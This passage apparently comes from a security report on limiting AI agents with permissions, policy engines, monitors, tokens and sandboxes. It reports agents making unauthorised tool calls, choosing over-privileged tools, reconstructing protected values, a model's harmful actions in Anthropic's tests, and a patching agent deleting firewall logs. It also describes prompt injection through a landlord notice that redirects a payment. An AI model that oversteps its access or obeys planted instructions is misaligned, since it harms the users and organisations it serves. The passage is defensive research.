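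*Subjects, Not Authors* (2026) cites a test of software that sits between agents and their tools. When only the prompt restricted the agents, the rate of unauthorised tool calls was 48.5% to 68.5%. Listing the allowed tools in the prompt reduced this to between 4% and 37%, and removing the agents' access to all other tools reduced it to zero. Clear instructions are therefore worth writing, but few employers would accept the remaining rate for salary records.

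Millstone and colleagues, who work for a company with its own enforcement product, tested agents on simulated versions of two business systems. With prompts alone, 57.6% of trials in the main comparison failed. A trial failed if protected data reached the model, a protected value appeared in the answer, or a forbidden change took effect. The first criterion makes it hard to interpret the figure as a measure of disobedience, because an agent may open a record it needs and find protected data inside.

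Sometimes a model cannot obey a rule because it lacks the necessary facts. For example, it cannot follow a rule against writing to former clients if it cannot tell who is a former client. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) tested agents on tasks that looked harmless unless one knew certain facts about the people or data involved. Without the policy in the prompt, each model broke it in 54 to 59 of 60 risky cases. Adding the general rules without the facts reduced violations inconsistently and did not eliminate them.

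Agents may also become less likely to obey prohibitions during long tasks. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (2026) gave models rules near the start of a conversation and tested compliance on later turns. Models kept following rules that required them to produce something, but they became less likely to follow rules against producing something. The rules concerned formatting and style, so the result may not carry over to dangerous actions. If it does, an agent might still add a required reference number to every message but stop obeying the rule "never open salary records".

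Repeating the rules to an agent does not fully prevent violations. In *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (2026), agents received their constraints at every step and could still violate them. However, the researchers avoided the most capable models because those would have violated the constraints too rarely to study.

Developers often use prompts to state limits that code could enforce. *When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (2026) examined how agentic systems constrain their calls to language models. Code enforced 78% of all constraints, but 67% of constraints at the prompt stage were only requests to the model. Across 27 systems, 268 of these requests concerned things that code can always check, such as the length of a list or a set of allowed names.

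### The argument for limits outside the model

The case for enforcing limits outside the model can be set out in steps:

1. A model follows an instruction only with some probability.
2. Over many actions, errors and attackers find the cases in which it does not.
3. Nobody can undo some of the resulting actions.
4. Therefore, an organisation must apply the limits that matter outside the model.

The measurements support the first premise for current models, and the second follows partly from arithmetic. If an agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of breaking a rule at each opportunity, and the opportunities are independent, the chance of at least one violation in *n* opportunities is 1 − 0.999ⁿ, or about 63% for 1,000 opportunities. An attacker can also cause a violation deliberately by changing the wording until one version works.

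The conclusion covers only some limits because of the third premise. If an agent sends an invitation in the wrong tone, the employer can correct it in the next message, so a request to be polite can stay in the prompt.

The argument also depends on a check outside the model failing less often than the model does, or at least failing in ways people can find and fix. Otherwise, the employer might only be replacing one unreliable safeguard with another.

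### Objections and replies

Models are becoming more reliable, which weakens the first premise. In Anthropic's replication, two newer models took the harmful action about 30% of the time, compared with 80% for Mythos 5. A report discussed in *Subjects, Not Authors* found that a production system prompt and the software around a model could reduce its measured tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. Once the rate is low enough, an external check is not worthwhile for minor, reversible actions.

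An employer relying on a stated limit to prevent serious breaches would need to know how often the agent breaks it in the employer's own setting, including under attack. Anthropic's pre-release tests had not revealed misalignment as severe as what it later found in Mythos 5. A more obedient model would still lack facts it was never given. Reliable obedience is still valuable as a second layer of protection, and Anthropic argues that its models should behave properly when other protections fail.

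Hard rules can also block useful work. When Millstone and colleagues enforced limits outside the agent, the failure rate fell from 57.6% to 0.2%, but the share of requests the agents fulfilled also fell substantially, from 79.1% to 60.9%. However, completion of allowed work without a failure or a leak rose by 21.8 percentage points. An employer handling salary data should probably accept this trade-off, while one whose agent searches public web pages may not need to.

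Agents do not usually keep repeating a request after it is refused. *AgentLTL* (2026) tested software that blocks a violating call and warns the model. Models repeated the blocked call about 4% of the time for the worst category of rule, and less than 1.1% for rules on the order and number of calls. These rates are encouraging, but they do not measure whether the models finished the task another way.

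The hardest objection to answer is that people misconfigure enforcement points too. Anthropic thought it had isolated its tests, but the earliest known incident happened in January 2026, six months before the company discovered any of the incidents.

People can test a configuration, but no comparable test can establish that a model will obey a stated limit in every future situation. Anthropic says that validating every internet access path before the tests could have revealed the problem. Someone could try to connect from inside the environment, and the result would hold until the configuration changed.

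Saltzer and Schroeder recommend denying access by default and listing what is allowed, so that a forgotten entry blocks a legitimate request and someone soon notices. If the list instead names what is forbidden, a forgotten entry lets a forbidden request through. Someone can still add a wrong permission under default denial, so an employer that has never tried to open a salary record through the agent's account knows only that someone intended to block it.

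### What a monitor can and cannot enforce

Even a perfect monitor can apply only certain kinds of limit. Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), proved this for monitors that watch a program's steps and halt it when the next step would break a policy. Such a monitor sees what has happened so far, but not what the program will do later or would have done in other circumstances. A policy it can enforce must therefore meet three conditions:

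- Each run either satisfies or breaks the policy by itself, without comparison with other runs.
- Once a run has broken the policy, no later step can repair it.
- Every violation becomes visible after a finite number of steps.

Policies that meet these conditions are safety properties, which require that no "bad thing" ever happens. Schneider's example is a ban on sending messages after reading a file. The monitor needs only two states. It starts in "no file read", where the program may do anything. The first file read moves it to "file read", where it halts any attempt to send. The recruitment agent's rule against inviting anyone not on the shortlist is also a safety property.

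The definition of the bad event must be complete. There may be many ways to send a message, as Schneider notes, and the monitor must detect all of them. For example, if the recruitment agent can write a description into a calendar event that a candidate will see, it can send text that a monitor would miss if it covers only the email tool.

A monitor that can only halt the agent cannot guarantee that something good eventually happens. "Invite everyone on the shortlist" is not a safety property, because an agent that has not yet invited a candidate might still do so at the next step. In Schneider's commercial example, a monitor can stop a seller from acting further after a customer pays, but it cannot make the seller deliver. A deadline would make the failure visible, but halting the agent would not prevent it. Monitors that can insert actions as well as block them can enforce some further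 policies. For the shortlist, it is simpler for a recruiter to check whether anyone has not been invited.

The result also does not cover information flow, because that depends on comparing runs. An answer reveals a secret if a different secret would have produced a different answer. A monitor can prevent some leaks by enforcing a stricter rule, such as allowing no messages after the program reads the file. Such rules also block harmless messages, and the strictest would stop the program from doing anything.

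In tests by Millstone and colleagues, four answers contained an exact protected value that the enforcement software had kept out of the model's input, because the agents had reconstructed it. The same problem arises with a rule that applicants' sex must not influence their ranking. The employer cannot tell from a single ranking whether the agent followed the rule, and would have to rank the same applications again with the applicants' sex changed and compare the results.

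## Turning a written purpose into permissions

A monitor or a database role can only apply rules that someone has written. The recruitment agent's purpose is to rank applications and invite shortlisted applicants, but no server can check a request against that description. Someone has to turn the purpose into permissions and then compare those permissions with what the agent can do.

### Four sets of permissions

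The comparison uses four sets of permissions: S, those documented; N, those needed; G, those the agent actually holds; and U, those it used during some period, such as the last month. The difference G − S means everything in G that is not in S.

| Difference | Meaning | Example for the recruitment agent |
|---|---|---|
| G − S | Undocumented access | Its account can open salary records, which the scope does not list |
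| G − N | Over-privilege | It can move calendar events, but its task only requires creating them |
| N − G | A task that will fail | It cannot read interviewers' calendars, so it cannot find a free slot |
| U − S | An out-of-scope action that has already happened | The log shows that it moved an interview |

A permission can fall into more than one of these differences, and the combination suggests what to do. Salary access is both undocumented and unneeded, so the employer should remove it. Calendar access that the agent needs but nobody documented is in G − S but not in G − N. The owner should correct the record, because removing the permission would break the agent. U should always lie inside G. If the log shows an action outside G, whoever listed the agent's permissions missed a route by which it gets access.

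G is usually much larger than U. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a vendor's analysis of several cloud services in which accounts and other identities used only 1% of their permissions. It also cites a study of 447,000 automated GitHub workflows, of which 99.8% had more privileges than they needed. Neither figure is specific to AI agents.

The permissions an agent has used are a poor guide to the ones it needs. Cutting its access down to the permissions it has used removes those it needs only rarely, and can keep some it never needed, because agents do use unnecessary access. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) gave eleven models a choice between tools with different privileges. Six of them chose an over-privileged tool in more than 30% of scenarios, although a less privileged one would have been enough. Models did this more often after a tool had failed.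 Reviewers therefore have to check why the agent used a permission as well as whether it did.

### Counting effective access

G has to include every operation the agent can bring about, directly or indirectly, so a list of the permissions attached to the agent's own account can badly understate it. The account may belong to a group that inherits a role with read access to the whole staff directory. A user may have delegated access to the agent, or the agent may be able to instruct another agent with broader rights.

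Xu (2026), in *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, gives a usable definition of an agent's footprint. Let M(s) be the set of operations that permission s authorises. If an agent holds a set of permissions F, its footprint A(F) is the union of M(s) for every s in F. F is sufficient for a task T when T ⊆ A(F). Measuring the footprint therefore means counting operations rather than comparing permission names.

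The difference can be large. In Microsoft Graph, the interface to Microsoft's cloud services, two permissions each allow an application to list and create grants of access. One reaches 355 endpoints (addresses that accept a particular kind of request) and the other reaches 11. Microsoft rates both at privilege level 4 on a scale of 1 to 4, so an inventory of levels alone would not distinguish them. Because an agent with either permission can create new grants, G should also include any access the agent could give itself.

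*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends that a sub-agent never receive broader authority than its subtask requires. It also applies least privilege to the tools an agent can see, the values it fills in and the amount of data a tool returns. If a calendar tool returns the titles of private appointments when the agent needs only free and busy times, those titles are part of G too.

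### Finding out what a task needs

An engineer can estimate N by experiment, as *Aletheia* (2026) does for programming agents. It runs the agent on a task with all the permissions that a project's rules request, then runs it again from the same starting point with one permission removed. If the second result passes the same tests, the agent did not need that permission for that task, even if it was refused an operation and found another way.

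This is better evidence than an engineer's guess, but it covers only the tasks somebody tried. Removing permissions one at a time can also mislead. If either of two permissions is enough for a task, each looks unnecessary while the other is present, and an engineer who removes both will leave the agent unable to do it.

An engineer can work out which permissions conventional software needs from its code. *Permissions on the Loose* (2026), for example, looks up the permissions required by each request in a cloud function and treats those the developers granted as an upper limit. An agent's requests can't be listed in advance in the same way, because it chooses them as it works.

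Sometimes N has no single correct value. Xu generated tasks from the permission tables that Microsoft and Google publish, then looked for the smallest set of permissions that would let an application perform each one. For 29.8% to 33.3% of the Microsoft Graph tasks, depending on the type of authorisation, there were at least two minimal sets with footprints that did not contain each other. The same was true of 3.2% of the tasks built from Google's resources. Because the tasks came from the tables, the rates may differ for the work agents do in practice.

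One of the Google examples is reading project information in BigQuery, a data-analysis service. A permission for BigQuery covers 286 operations in 10 services, and some of those operations change data. A read-only permission for the wider cloud platform covers 565 operations in 27 services. It exposes more data but cannot alter it, so the better choice depends on whether the organisation is more worried about damage or exposure. An assessor cannot simply check that S equals N here. The owner has to choose, and the permission inventory should give the reason.

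Xu also asked six leading models to choose from lists of sufficient permissions. They chose a minimal set in 99.0% of 1,708 decisions, but in 22.1% of decisions another option was at least as good on all four of Xu's measures of risk, which included the number of operations and the number of services reached. A model can therefore propose a sensible shortlist of permissions, but it should show the alternatives to whoever approves the permissions.

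### Where permissions fall short of a purpose

Even the best permission only approximates a purpose, because the same action can serve different purposes. The recruitment agent reads an application the same way whether it is going to rank the applicant or collect phone numbers for a sales list. Tschantz, Datta and Wing, in *Formalizing and Enforcing Purpose Restrictions in Privacy Policies* (2012), argued that an action is for a purpose when it is part of a plan to further that purpose. On this view, the read alone is not enough to determine its purpose. An employer can restrict which applications the agent reads and what it can do afterwards, but cannot write a read permission that applies only when the agent is reading in order to rank.

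Permissions match a task's purpose more closely when they restrict the values in a request as well as the tool. *Ajar* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a banking task in which a user asks an agent to read a landlord's notice and adjust the rent, which means changing scheduled payment 7 to 1,200. An attacker's text in the notice tells the agent to redirect payment 6, a music subscription, to the attacker's account. Both requests use the same tool, so permission to use that tool allows both. OAuth permissions often have this weakness, according to *PAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues), because they allow transfers in general when the user's task implies one transfer of a particular amount to a particular person.

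Permissions that are harmless separately can also be dangerous together. An agent that reads confidential files but cannot send anything cannot leak them, and an agent that sends messages but reads nothing confidential has nothing to leak. An agent with both permissions can. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *FAVA*, write a rule against this combination as a formula:

∀v ¬(secret(v) ∧ send(v))

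Here v is any step the agent takes. The formula prohibits a step that both carries secret data and sends something over the network. The "secret" label passes from each step to any later step that uses its data, so copying a file or asking a model to summarise it does not remove the label. Only a function that the organisation has specifically trusted to strip out secrets can remove it.

The two permissions may belong to different agents. Suppose the recruitment agent saves its reasons for each ranking in a shared folder, and a newsletter agent can read that folder and publish to the company website. Someone who reviewed each agent separately could approve both. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) therefore proposes analysing permissions across all of an organisation's agents before they run, to find combinations that need an approval step or a redesign.

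The confused deputy, the pattern in the cyber agencies' procurement scenario, shows that it also matters who is behind a request. Norm Hardy named it in *The Confused Deputy* (1988), after a case involving a compiler, a program that translates source code. The compiler had permission to write in a system directory because it kept usage statistics there. Users could choose where it saved debugging output, and one user gave the name of the billing file in that directory. The user wasn't allowed to change that file, but the compiler was, so it overwrote the billing records. The compiler needed its permission and used it in the right directory, but it had no way to use the user's permissions when saving the debugging output and its own when saving the statistics.

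An agent can be confused in the same way. If a recruiter without access to salaries asks a payroll agent for a colleague's pay, the agent's own permissions allow it to answer. The server can prevent this by allowing only actions that both the agent and the person asking may perform. That check does not stop an instruction hidden in a CV, because the agent reads it while working for a recruiter who has full rights to send invitations, so the rule itself has to limit whom the agent may invite.

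### Rules for a purpose and rules for a task

Under purpose-based access control, the organisation labels data with the purposes it may serve, and the system checks the stated purpose of each request against those labels. An employer could label job applications "recruitment" and refuse a request from a marketing tool. It is hard to know whether the stated purpose is true. If the agent supplies it, an attacker who controls the agent can make it supply "recruitment" too. It is safer for the employer's software to set the purpose when it starts the agent, although every action in that run then carries the same label.

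Another approach is to write a new policy for each task. *Contextual Agent Security* (2025) argues for this because people who write fixed rules cannot foresee every context, so their rules allow too much in some and too little in others. *Secure and Efficient Access Control for Computer-Use Agents via Context Space* (2025) still uses rules that people or models write in advance, but applies different rules to the same function depending on what the user intends. Its developers still have to anticipate those intentions.

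Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sapien*, describe a general assistant that can send money. It should do so when the user asks it to refund whoever paid them last week, but sending money when the user asks for a summary of their inbox would be theft. Before the agent starts on the refund, a separate model writes a policy from the user's request and the tools' documentation. The policy requires the agent to list the transactions first, then lets it send money only to a sender and for an amount that appear in them. The model that writes the policy never sees emails or web pages, so text planted there cannot change the policy.

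Agents restricted by these policies completed almost as many tasks as unrestricted agents. The policies ruled out 93% to 95% of attacks on one benchmark and 62% to 85% on another with longer tasks, even assuming the attacker fully controlled the agent. Some looseness is unavoidable because, as Tiffany and colleagues point out, no exact rule can define whether an email faithfully summarises a document, and a vague request produces a broad policy.

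Sharma, Lin and colleagues measured how closely such rules fit their tasks. For each of 97 harmless tasks, they offered each system calls that the task needed and calls that it did not. Progent has a model write a list of allowed tools and values, which it updates as results arrive. AC4A has a model write its policy once per task. CaMeL has a model write a program for the task and then tracks where each value came from. The table gives the results with Claude Sonnet 5 as the model and includes two simple lists for comparison.

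| Rules | Unneeded calls allowed, weighted by possible harm | Needed calls allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Names of the tools the task needs | 35.5% | 100% |
| AC4A | 11.1% | 71.5% |
| Progent | 10.3% | 90.2% |
| CaMeL | 9.0% | 70.0% |
| Exact values from the known solution | 0.2% | 91% |

All three systems restricted agents much more tightly than a list of tool names did, and the differences between them in the first column are too small to rank them. They differed far more in how much useful work they blocked. AC4A reduced the share of tasks completed by 35.1 percentage points and CaMeL by 21.6, while Progent did not reduce it. An organisation that compared only the number of attacks stopped could easily choose a system that its staff would soon want to switch off.

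The recruitment agent has a single purpose, so fixed rules suit it better, and its owner can read and approve them once. A general assistant probably needs rules for each task, but nobody will review thousands of them. Its authorised scope can still serve as an outer limit. *Agenra* (Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) checks every action against the user's permissions for the task and a separate ceiling set for the application, so a task policy that is too broad cannot take the agent outside what the organisation approved.

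### Translating prose into rules

Whichever kind of rule an organisation chooses, someone has to translate ordinary sentences into a form that software can apply. The software is usually a policy engine, which checks each request against the rules and returns "allow" or "deny". Rego and Cedar are two languages for writing these rules.

The translator first breaks each sentence into parts. "The agent may invite shortlisted candidates to interview for this post" contains a decision (allow), a subject (the recruitment agent), an action (send an invitation), a resource (a candidate's application) and two conditions (the candidate is on the shortlist, and the application is for this post). The translator then matches each part to something the system records, such as a status field, and writes the rule in code. Often the system doesn't record everything the rule needs. For example, if the recruitment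 software stores a status for each person but not for each application, no rule can limit invitations to candidates shortlisted for this post until someone changes the data.

People who turn written rules into permissions by hand tend to cover only some of them. Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026), in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, report that researchers working on a medical records agent had hand-coded 23 of their 88 written rules. Mondl and colleagues had one model write Cedar policies from the same 88 rules, and used a syntax checker and other model calls to critique the drafts. The resulting policies covered more of the rules than the hand-coded ones.

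Coverage does not show that the rules were correct, however. Mondl and colleagues replayed recorded runs of the agent through their policies. On the ordinary tasks with the benchmark's standard tools, the policies blocked all 89 runs in which the agent tried to change a record. The researchers count these blocks as violations caught, but a rule that banned every change would have produced the same score. Mondl and colleagues themselves warn that developers faced with overly narrow policies may disable the protection entirely.

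### How often translations are too loose or too tight

A policy is too loose if it allows something the prose forbids, and too tight if it denies something the prose allows. A single accuracy figure may not show which error occurred.

Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy (2026), in *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies*, tested 372 written rules. A model given each rule in one simple prompt produced Rego policies that passed all their checks for 15.3% of the rules. A process that split each rule into parts, checked the terms against a list and tested the code raised this to 50.3%. In most of the remaining failures, the process produced no policy, so a system that denies access by default would block access the rule was meant to allow.

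When the simple prompt did produce code, the code often left out a restriction. For example, it could turn "the assigned nurse" into any nurse, or drop "for their team". It omitted the ownership condition, such as a limit to a person's own records, in 3 of the 5 rules that had one, and the status condition in 4 of 9. For 5 of 8 prohibitions, it included no active prohibition, so another rule could still allow the action. Across these 22 cases, the simple prompt made 12 such errors and the longer process made one, but the samples are too small to give reliable rates.

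Vatsa, Shome and colleagues (2026) used a stricter test in *AutoCedar*. They wrote 200 cases with a known correct policy and used a solver to check whether the generated policy allowed exactly the same requests. A model generating policies directly succeeded in 132 cases. Their system, which breaks the requirements into small pieces for review before any policy is written, succeeded in 178. Of its other 22 runs, 3 did not finish and 19 produced a wrong policy, of which 16 were too loose, 2 were too tight and 1 was both. In an earlier study they cite, models rebuilt existing policies from descriptions. Models without step-by-step reasoning produced an equivalent policy 45.8% of the time, compared with 93.7% for models with it.

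*FAVA* reports the opposite problem, blocking too much. Its model extracts permissions from a task description, a solver checks them, and the software blocks anything that remains ambiguous. On two of its test sets, it let through only 7 of the 504 cases it should have blocked, but it also blocked 69 of the 72 harmless ones. Accuracy across all four test sets was still 90.5% because harmful cases far outnumbered harmless ones. In this form, the system would be close to unusable for an employer whose agent mostly does legitimate work.

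A model can write a policy that is too broad in some places and too narrow in others. *Do Coding Agents Understand Least-Privilege Authorization?* asked models which files an agent should be able to read, write or execute for each of 120 tasks. According to *Trust Is Not a Score* (2026), leading models left out permissions that the task needed while granting others that were unused or sensitive. Telling a model to be stricter would not fix this, because it would probably remove more of the needed permissions too.

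### Proving that one policy stays inside another

A solver can check a policy on all requests, not just the selected ones that tests cover. It checks whether every request the new policy allows is also allowed by a reference policy, which sets the outer limit of what the organisation will accept.

Part of the recruitment agent's record can serve as an example. Let x be any possible request to send an invitation. The reference policy R allows x if the candidate is on the shortlist, the slot is free and the agent has sent fewer than 12 invitations:

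R(x) = shortlisted(x) ∧ free(x) ∧ sent(x) < 12

Suppose a model translates "fewer than 12" slightly wrongly and produces policy P:

P(x) = shortlisted(x) ∧ free(x) ∧ sent(x) ≤ 12

P stays inside R if P(x) implies R(x) for every x. The solver looks for an exception, a request that P allows and R denies:

∃x (P(x) ∧ ¬R(x))

P requires a shortlisted candidate and a free slot, so R can deny the request only if sent(x) is at least 12. P also requires sent(x) to be at most 12. The solver therefore returns a counterexample with sent(x) = 12, in which the agent sends a thirteenth invitation. Someone testing the policy with 3 and then 20 earlier invitations would have seen the right answer both times.

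The employer corrects the limit and also decides to allow interviews only during office hours:

P′(x) = shortlisted(x) ∧ free(x) ∧ sent(x) < 12 ∧ 9 ≤ hour(x) < 17

R denies a request only if the candidate is not on the shortlist, the slot is not free, or the agent has sent at least 12 invitations. Each of these contradicts a condition in P′, so no request can satisfy P′(x) ∧ ¬R(x), and the solver returns "unsatisfiable". This proves that P′ never allows a request that R denies, whether it comes from the agent or an attacker.

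This proof detects only policies that are too loose. A policy that denies everything would also pass, because it allows no request that R could deny. Vatsa and colleagues therefore use two references, a "floor" of requests that the policy must allow and a "ceiling" outside which it must allow nothing. When a check fails, their software sends the model feedback on whether to tighten or loosen the policy, with a counterexample where there is one. In a test on 100 tasks, models given only the task description and the list of valid terms met the references in 85 cases. With the full feedback, they met them in all 100.

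*ActGov* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kind of search to check policies against general safety requirements. A solver looks for any combination of recorded facts that the policy would accept but a requirement forbids, and the policy goes into service only if the solver finds none. *Synthesizing Access Control Policies using Large Language Models* (2025) instead uses a solver to compare generated policies with known-correct ones by how permissive they are.

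Checking each request separately is not enough when permissions can be used up. Shivakumar and colleagues give the example of a task that may delete files A and B once each. The software searches its permissions in order, and the first allows one deletion of B while the next allows one deletion of A. If someone widens the first permission to cover either file, deleting A first uses it up, and the agent can no longer delete B. The agent can also now delete A twice, which the task does not allow. To catch changes that block legitimate sequences, their software checks whether every sequence of actions that worked before a change still works afterwards. Of 51 test changes, it approved all 21 that preserved the old sequences and none of the other 30.

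### Whether the reference expresses the prose

A solver compares formulas, so it cannot check whether the reference policy matches what the owner wrote. In the 200-case test, all 197 policies that *AutoCedar* completed passed the solver's checks, including 19 that were wrong because of mistakes already in the reference policy. Vatsa and colleagues therefore say their guarantee covers the approved plan, not the intent behind it.

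The invitation rule could have such a mistake. R requires the candidate to be "shortlisted", but the documented purpose covers one advertised post. If the software stores a single status for each person, someone shortlisted for a sales job also counts as shortlisted when the agent is filling an accounting job. R and P′ both allow that invitation, and the proof still holds because both policies use the same inadequate field.

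Translating the finished rules back into prose and comparing the result with the original can reveal these errors. *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (2026) tested this on 31 translation errors that had survived earlier steps. A model comparing the two versions caught 26, and a model from a different family caught 24. The missed errors had lost a condition or named the wrong object but stayed close to the original wording. Losing "for this post" would be an error of this kind.

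The owner is better placed to catch a mistake in the policy, particularly when asked about a specific case. A head of recruitment would find it hard to say whether a formula matches the purpose, but could easily say whether the agent may invite someone who is on the shortlist for a different job. Vatsa and colleagues asked 14 people to judge policies against concrete requests, and the participants preferred the new system's version in 82 of 98 answers. The study did not measure whether human reviewers would find mistakes in a reference policy before a solver relied on it.

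## Limiting credentials, accounts and the execution environment

After an owner approves a set of permissions, someone has to configure them in the several systems that the agent's requests pass through. The agent's software needs a tool for the action, the agent has to prove its identity and present a token, and the target system has to allow the agent's account to make the request. The machine the agent runs on also restricts which files and network addresses the agent can reach. These controls apply whatever the model outputs, but each can enforce only some kinds of limit.

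### Installed tools

The simplest limit is to leave a tool out. If no installed tool can send a rejection letter, the model may still output a call for one, but no function will run. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies recommend an allow list of approved tools and versions. Versions matter because an update can add functions that nobody approved. The agencies also warn that attackers publish malicious tools under names similar to those of legitimate ones, and that agents more often choose tools with persuasive descriptions.

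A tool list does little to restrict an agent if one of the tools is general, such as a shell that runs any operating system command. If an agent only has to write its output to a file, OWASP recommends giving it a tool that does nothing else. A computer-use agent is the extreme case because its only tool is control of a screen and keyboard. IMDA notes that it can do anything a person could do there, so the limits have to come from its account and its machine.

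Even a list of narrow tools limits only the kinds of action an agent can take, so a list that lets the agent read applications can't restrict it to those for one job.

### The agent's own identity

A system can apply an agent's permissions only if it can tell which agent is calling. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise giving each agent its own cryptographic keys or certificates and listing it in a registry. Other systems should then refuse any agent or key that is missing from the registry.

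SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone) lets an agent prove its identity without a password stored in a settings file. When the agent's process starts, separate software checks details such as which machine it runs on and which program image started it. If these details match a registered entry, the software issues the agent a short-lived certificate. The agent and the target system then use certificates to prove their identities to each other before exchanging data.

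A SPIFFE certificate identifies a program but does not list what the program may do. According to Forkast's *What is agent identity*, SPIFFE has no extensions yet for limiting an agent's capabilities or recording a chain of delegation. An agent following a planted instruction still presents the same valid certificate.

### Shared accounts and borrowed rights

Many agents have no identity of their own. Suppose the recruitment agent and a payroll agent log in through one service account. The account has to hold everything either agent needs:

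G(shared) ⊇ N(recruitment) ∪ N(payroll)

A recruitment agent that shares an account with a payroll agent can open the salary records the payroll agent needs, even if its own recorded scope excludes them. The log shows one account for both agents, so nobody can tell which permissions each one used. The employer also can't shut off one agent without shutting off the other, as the software vendor DataRobot points out in *What a first-class agent identity actually is*.

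When the agent runs under a recruiter's own login, its granted permissions, G, are whatever the recruiter may do, regardless of its documented scope. If the recruiter is promoted and gains access to salaries, so does the agent. *Back to the Future*, a post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes running agents under the user's own login as common on people's own computers. The log attributes the agent's actions to the user, which makes it hard to prove afterwards who did what.

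People choose these arrangements because they are quick to set up. NIST accepts that consumers will keep sharing their passwords with agents until the secure method is also the easy one. Until then, a business such as the gym in the booking case may struggle to tell a member from the member's agent.

### Tokens and OAuth

OAuth lets an agent use a service without holding the user's password. The agent's software asks an authorisation server for certain access, and a user or administrator approves it. The server then issues a token, which the agent attaches to its requests. A simplified token for the recruitment agent might contain:

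```json
{
  "sub": "recruiter-12",
  "act": { "sub": "recruitment-agent" },
  "aud": "recruitment-database",
  "scope": "applications.read",
  "exp": 1796464800
}
```

Here `sub` is the person who asked, `act` is the agent acting for that person, `aud` is the only system that should accept the token, and `exp` is the time it expires. The database checks these values and the issuer's signature before it answers.

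The `scope` value is a permission label, a much narrower concept than the agent's authorised scope. Each service's developers choose the labels in advance, and the labels often don't match the task. Google Calendar, for instance, has a label for seeing only when people are free, but its labels for creating events also allow changing and deleting them. An employer can't use these labels to let an agent book interviews without also letting it cancel interviews.

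Rich Authorization Requests, an extension of OAuth, replace the label with a structured description:

```json
{
  "type": "interview_invitation",
  "actions": ["create"],
  "post": 417,
  "candidate": 88
}
```

A token with this content allows one invitation to one candidate. However, the authorisation server and the service both have to understand the description, and each service defines its own types. If a service hasn't defined any, the employer can only use the service's labels.

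### How long a token should last

According to NIST, organisations often give agents long-lived keys because that is the fastest way to get a prototype working, and then leave the keys unprotected in configuration files and logs. If a token expires after ten minutes, a thief can use it for at most ten minutes. A task-bound token restricts access further because it covers only one task and the server stops accepting it when the task ends.

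Short lifetimes also limit the damage from outdated access decisions. In one of the Australian Signals Directorate's scenarios, an organisation gives a customer support agent broad access at start-up, and the agent keeps relying on that first decision. An attacker compromises the agent's scheduling component, uses account-management functions that should have required a fresh check each time, and then reaches the agents that handle billing and refunds.

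Another extension, Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP), ties a token to a private key that the agent's software holds. The software signs each request with that key, so someone who copies only the token from a log can't use it.

None of these measures protects against prompt injection, because the manipulated agent's own software holds the key and signs the harmful request. The agent can also do a lot in ten minutes.

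### Acting for a user

An agent may act for several people within a single task, as the consultancy Infosys notes in Infosys' *Enterprise AI identity and access architecture*, but most authentication systems assume one individual. Token exchange, a published OAuth extension, lets a server combine the two identities:

1. The recruiter logs in, and the agent's software receives a token for the recruiter.
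2. The software sends that token and the agent's own token to the authorisation server, and asks for access to the recruitment database.
3. The server works out what both the recruiter and the agent may do, and issues a new token that names them both and covers only those actions.
4. The agent presents the new token to the database.

The employer has to configure the third step this way, because the standard also lets a server issue a token that names only the recruiter, which brings back the problem of borrowed rights. The standard also doesn't require the new token to be narrower than the old one.

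### Delegation to sub-agents

An agent that hands part of its work to a sub-agent should pass on only some of its rights. If the parent may perform the set of actions R₀, each sub-agent should receive a set inside it:

R₁ ⊆ R₀ and R₂ ⊆ R₀, so R₁ ∪ R₂ ⊆ R₀

Even if an attacker controls both sub-agents, together they can do nothing that the parent could not. For example, the recruitment agent might ask one sub-agent to find free interview slots and give it a token that gives access only to the times when interviewers are busy. A hidden instruction to this sub-agent could not make it open a CV.

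The guarantee fails if a sub-agent also has its own standing account. The sub-agent's rights are then R₁ plus whatever that account allows, so the parent can use the sub-agent to do things it could not do directly, which is another instance of the confused deputy problem.

An agent can delegate work and still follow IMDA's advice that it should be unable to pass on its authorisation, if it never hands over its own token and the authorisation server issues the sub-agent a new, narrower one. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners would forbid agents from changing their own privileges, and from making unapproved delegations without an expiry time and a record of who granted what.

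Token exchange can record the whole chain of agents in the token, but the standard requires the target system to base its access decision only on the token's main contents and the current agent. The earlier agents are listed for information. Tokens also restrict only what a sub-agent can fetch, so the parent agent can still paste an entire CV into the sub-agent's instructions.

### Accounts on the target system

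A valid token lets a request reach the target system, where the permissions of an account or role determine what the request can do. A database administrator can grant a role the right to read, add, change or delete data, separately for each table. Many databases can also limit a role to certain columns or rows. OWASP gives the example of an agent that recommends purchases, which may need only read access to the products table.

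Cloud services use written access policies for the same purpose. On Amazon's cloud, a statement that lets an agent read the files for one advertised post might look like this:

```json
{
  "Effect": "Allow",
  "Action": "s3:GetObject",
  "Resource": "arn:aws:s3:::applications/post-417/*"
}
```

Amazon's system blocks any action that no policy statement allows, and a "Deny" statement overrides any that allow it. When software temporarily takes on a role, it can attach a further policy for that session. The session then has only the permissions that both policies allow. This is a practical way to give a sub-agent fewer rights.

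Database grants and cloud policies restrict which operations an agent can perform, on which resources, and under a few conditions, such as the time of a request or the network it comes from. They don't control what the agent does with the data afterwards, and an agent whose role lets it read applications can read all of them in a minute unless something limits how many it can read.

### The sandbox and the network

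An agent that runs code or commands can also do harm without calling any outside system, for example by reading a password file on its own machine. A sandbox restricts the process itself. A container, one common type, gives a process its own view of the file system. The employer can limit that view to the agent's program, as read-only files, and one folder for temporary work. A container shares the core of the operating system with its host, so a flaw in that core may let the process escape. A virtual machine runs a separate operating system and isolates the process more strongly, but it usually uses more memory and takes longer to start.

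The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend running agents in an environment where they can't write to the logs. In such an environment, the patching agent in their example could not have deleted the firewall logs.

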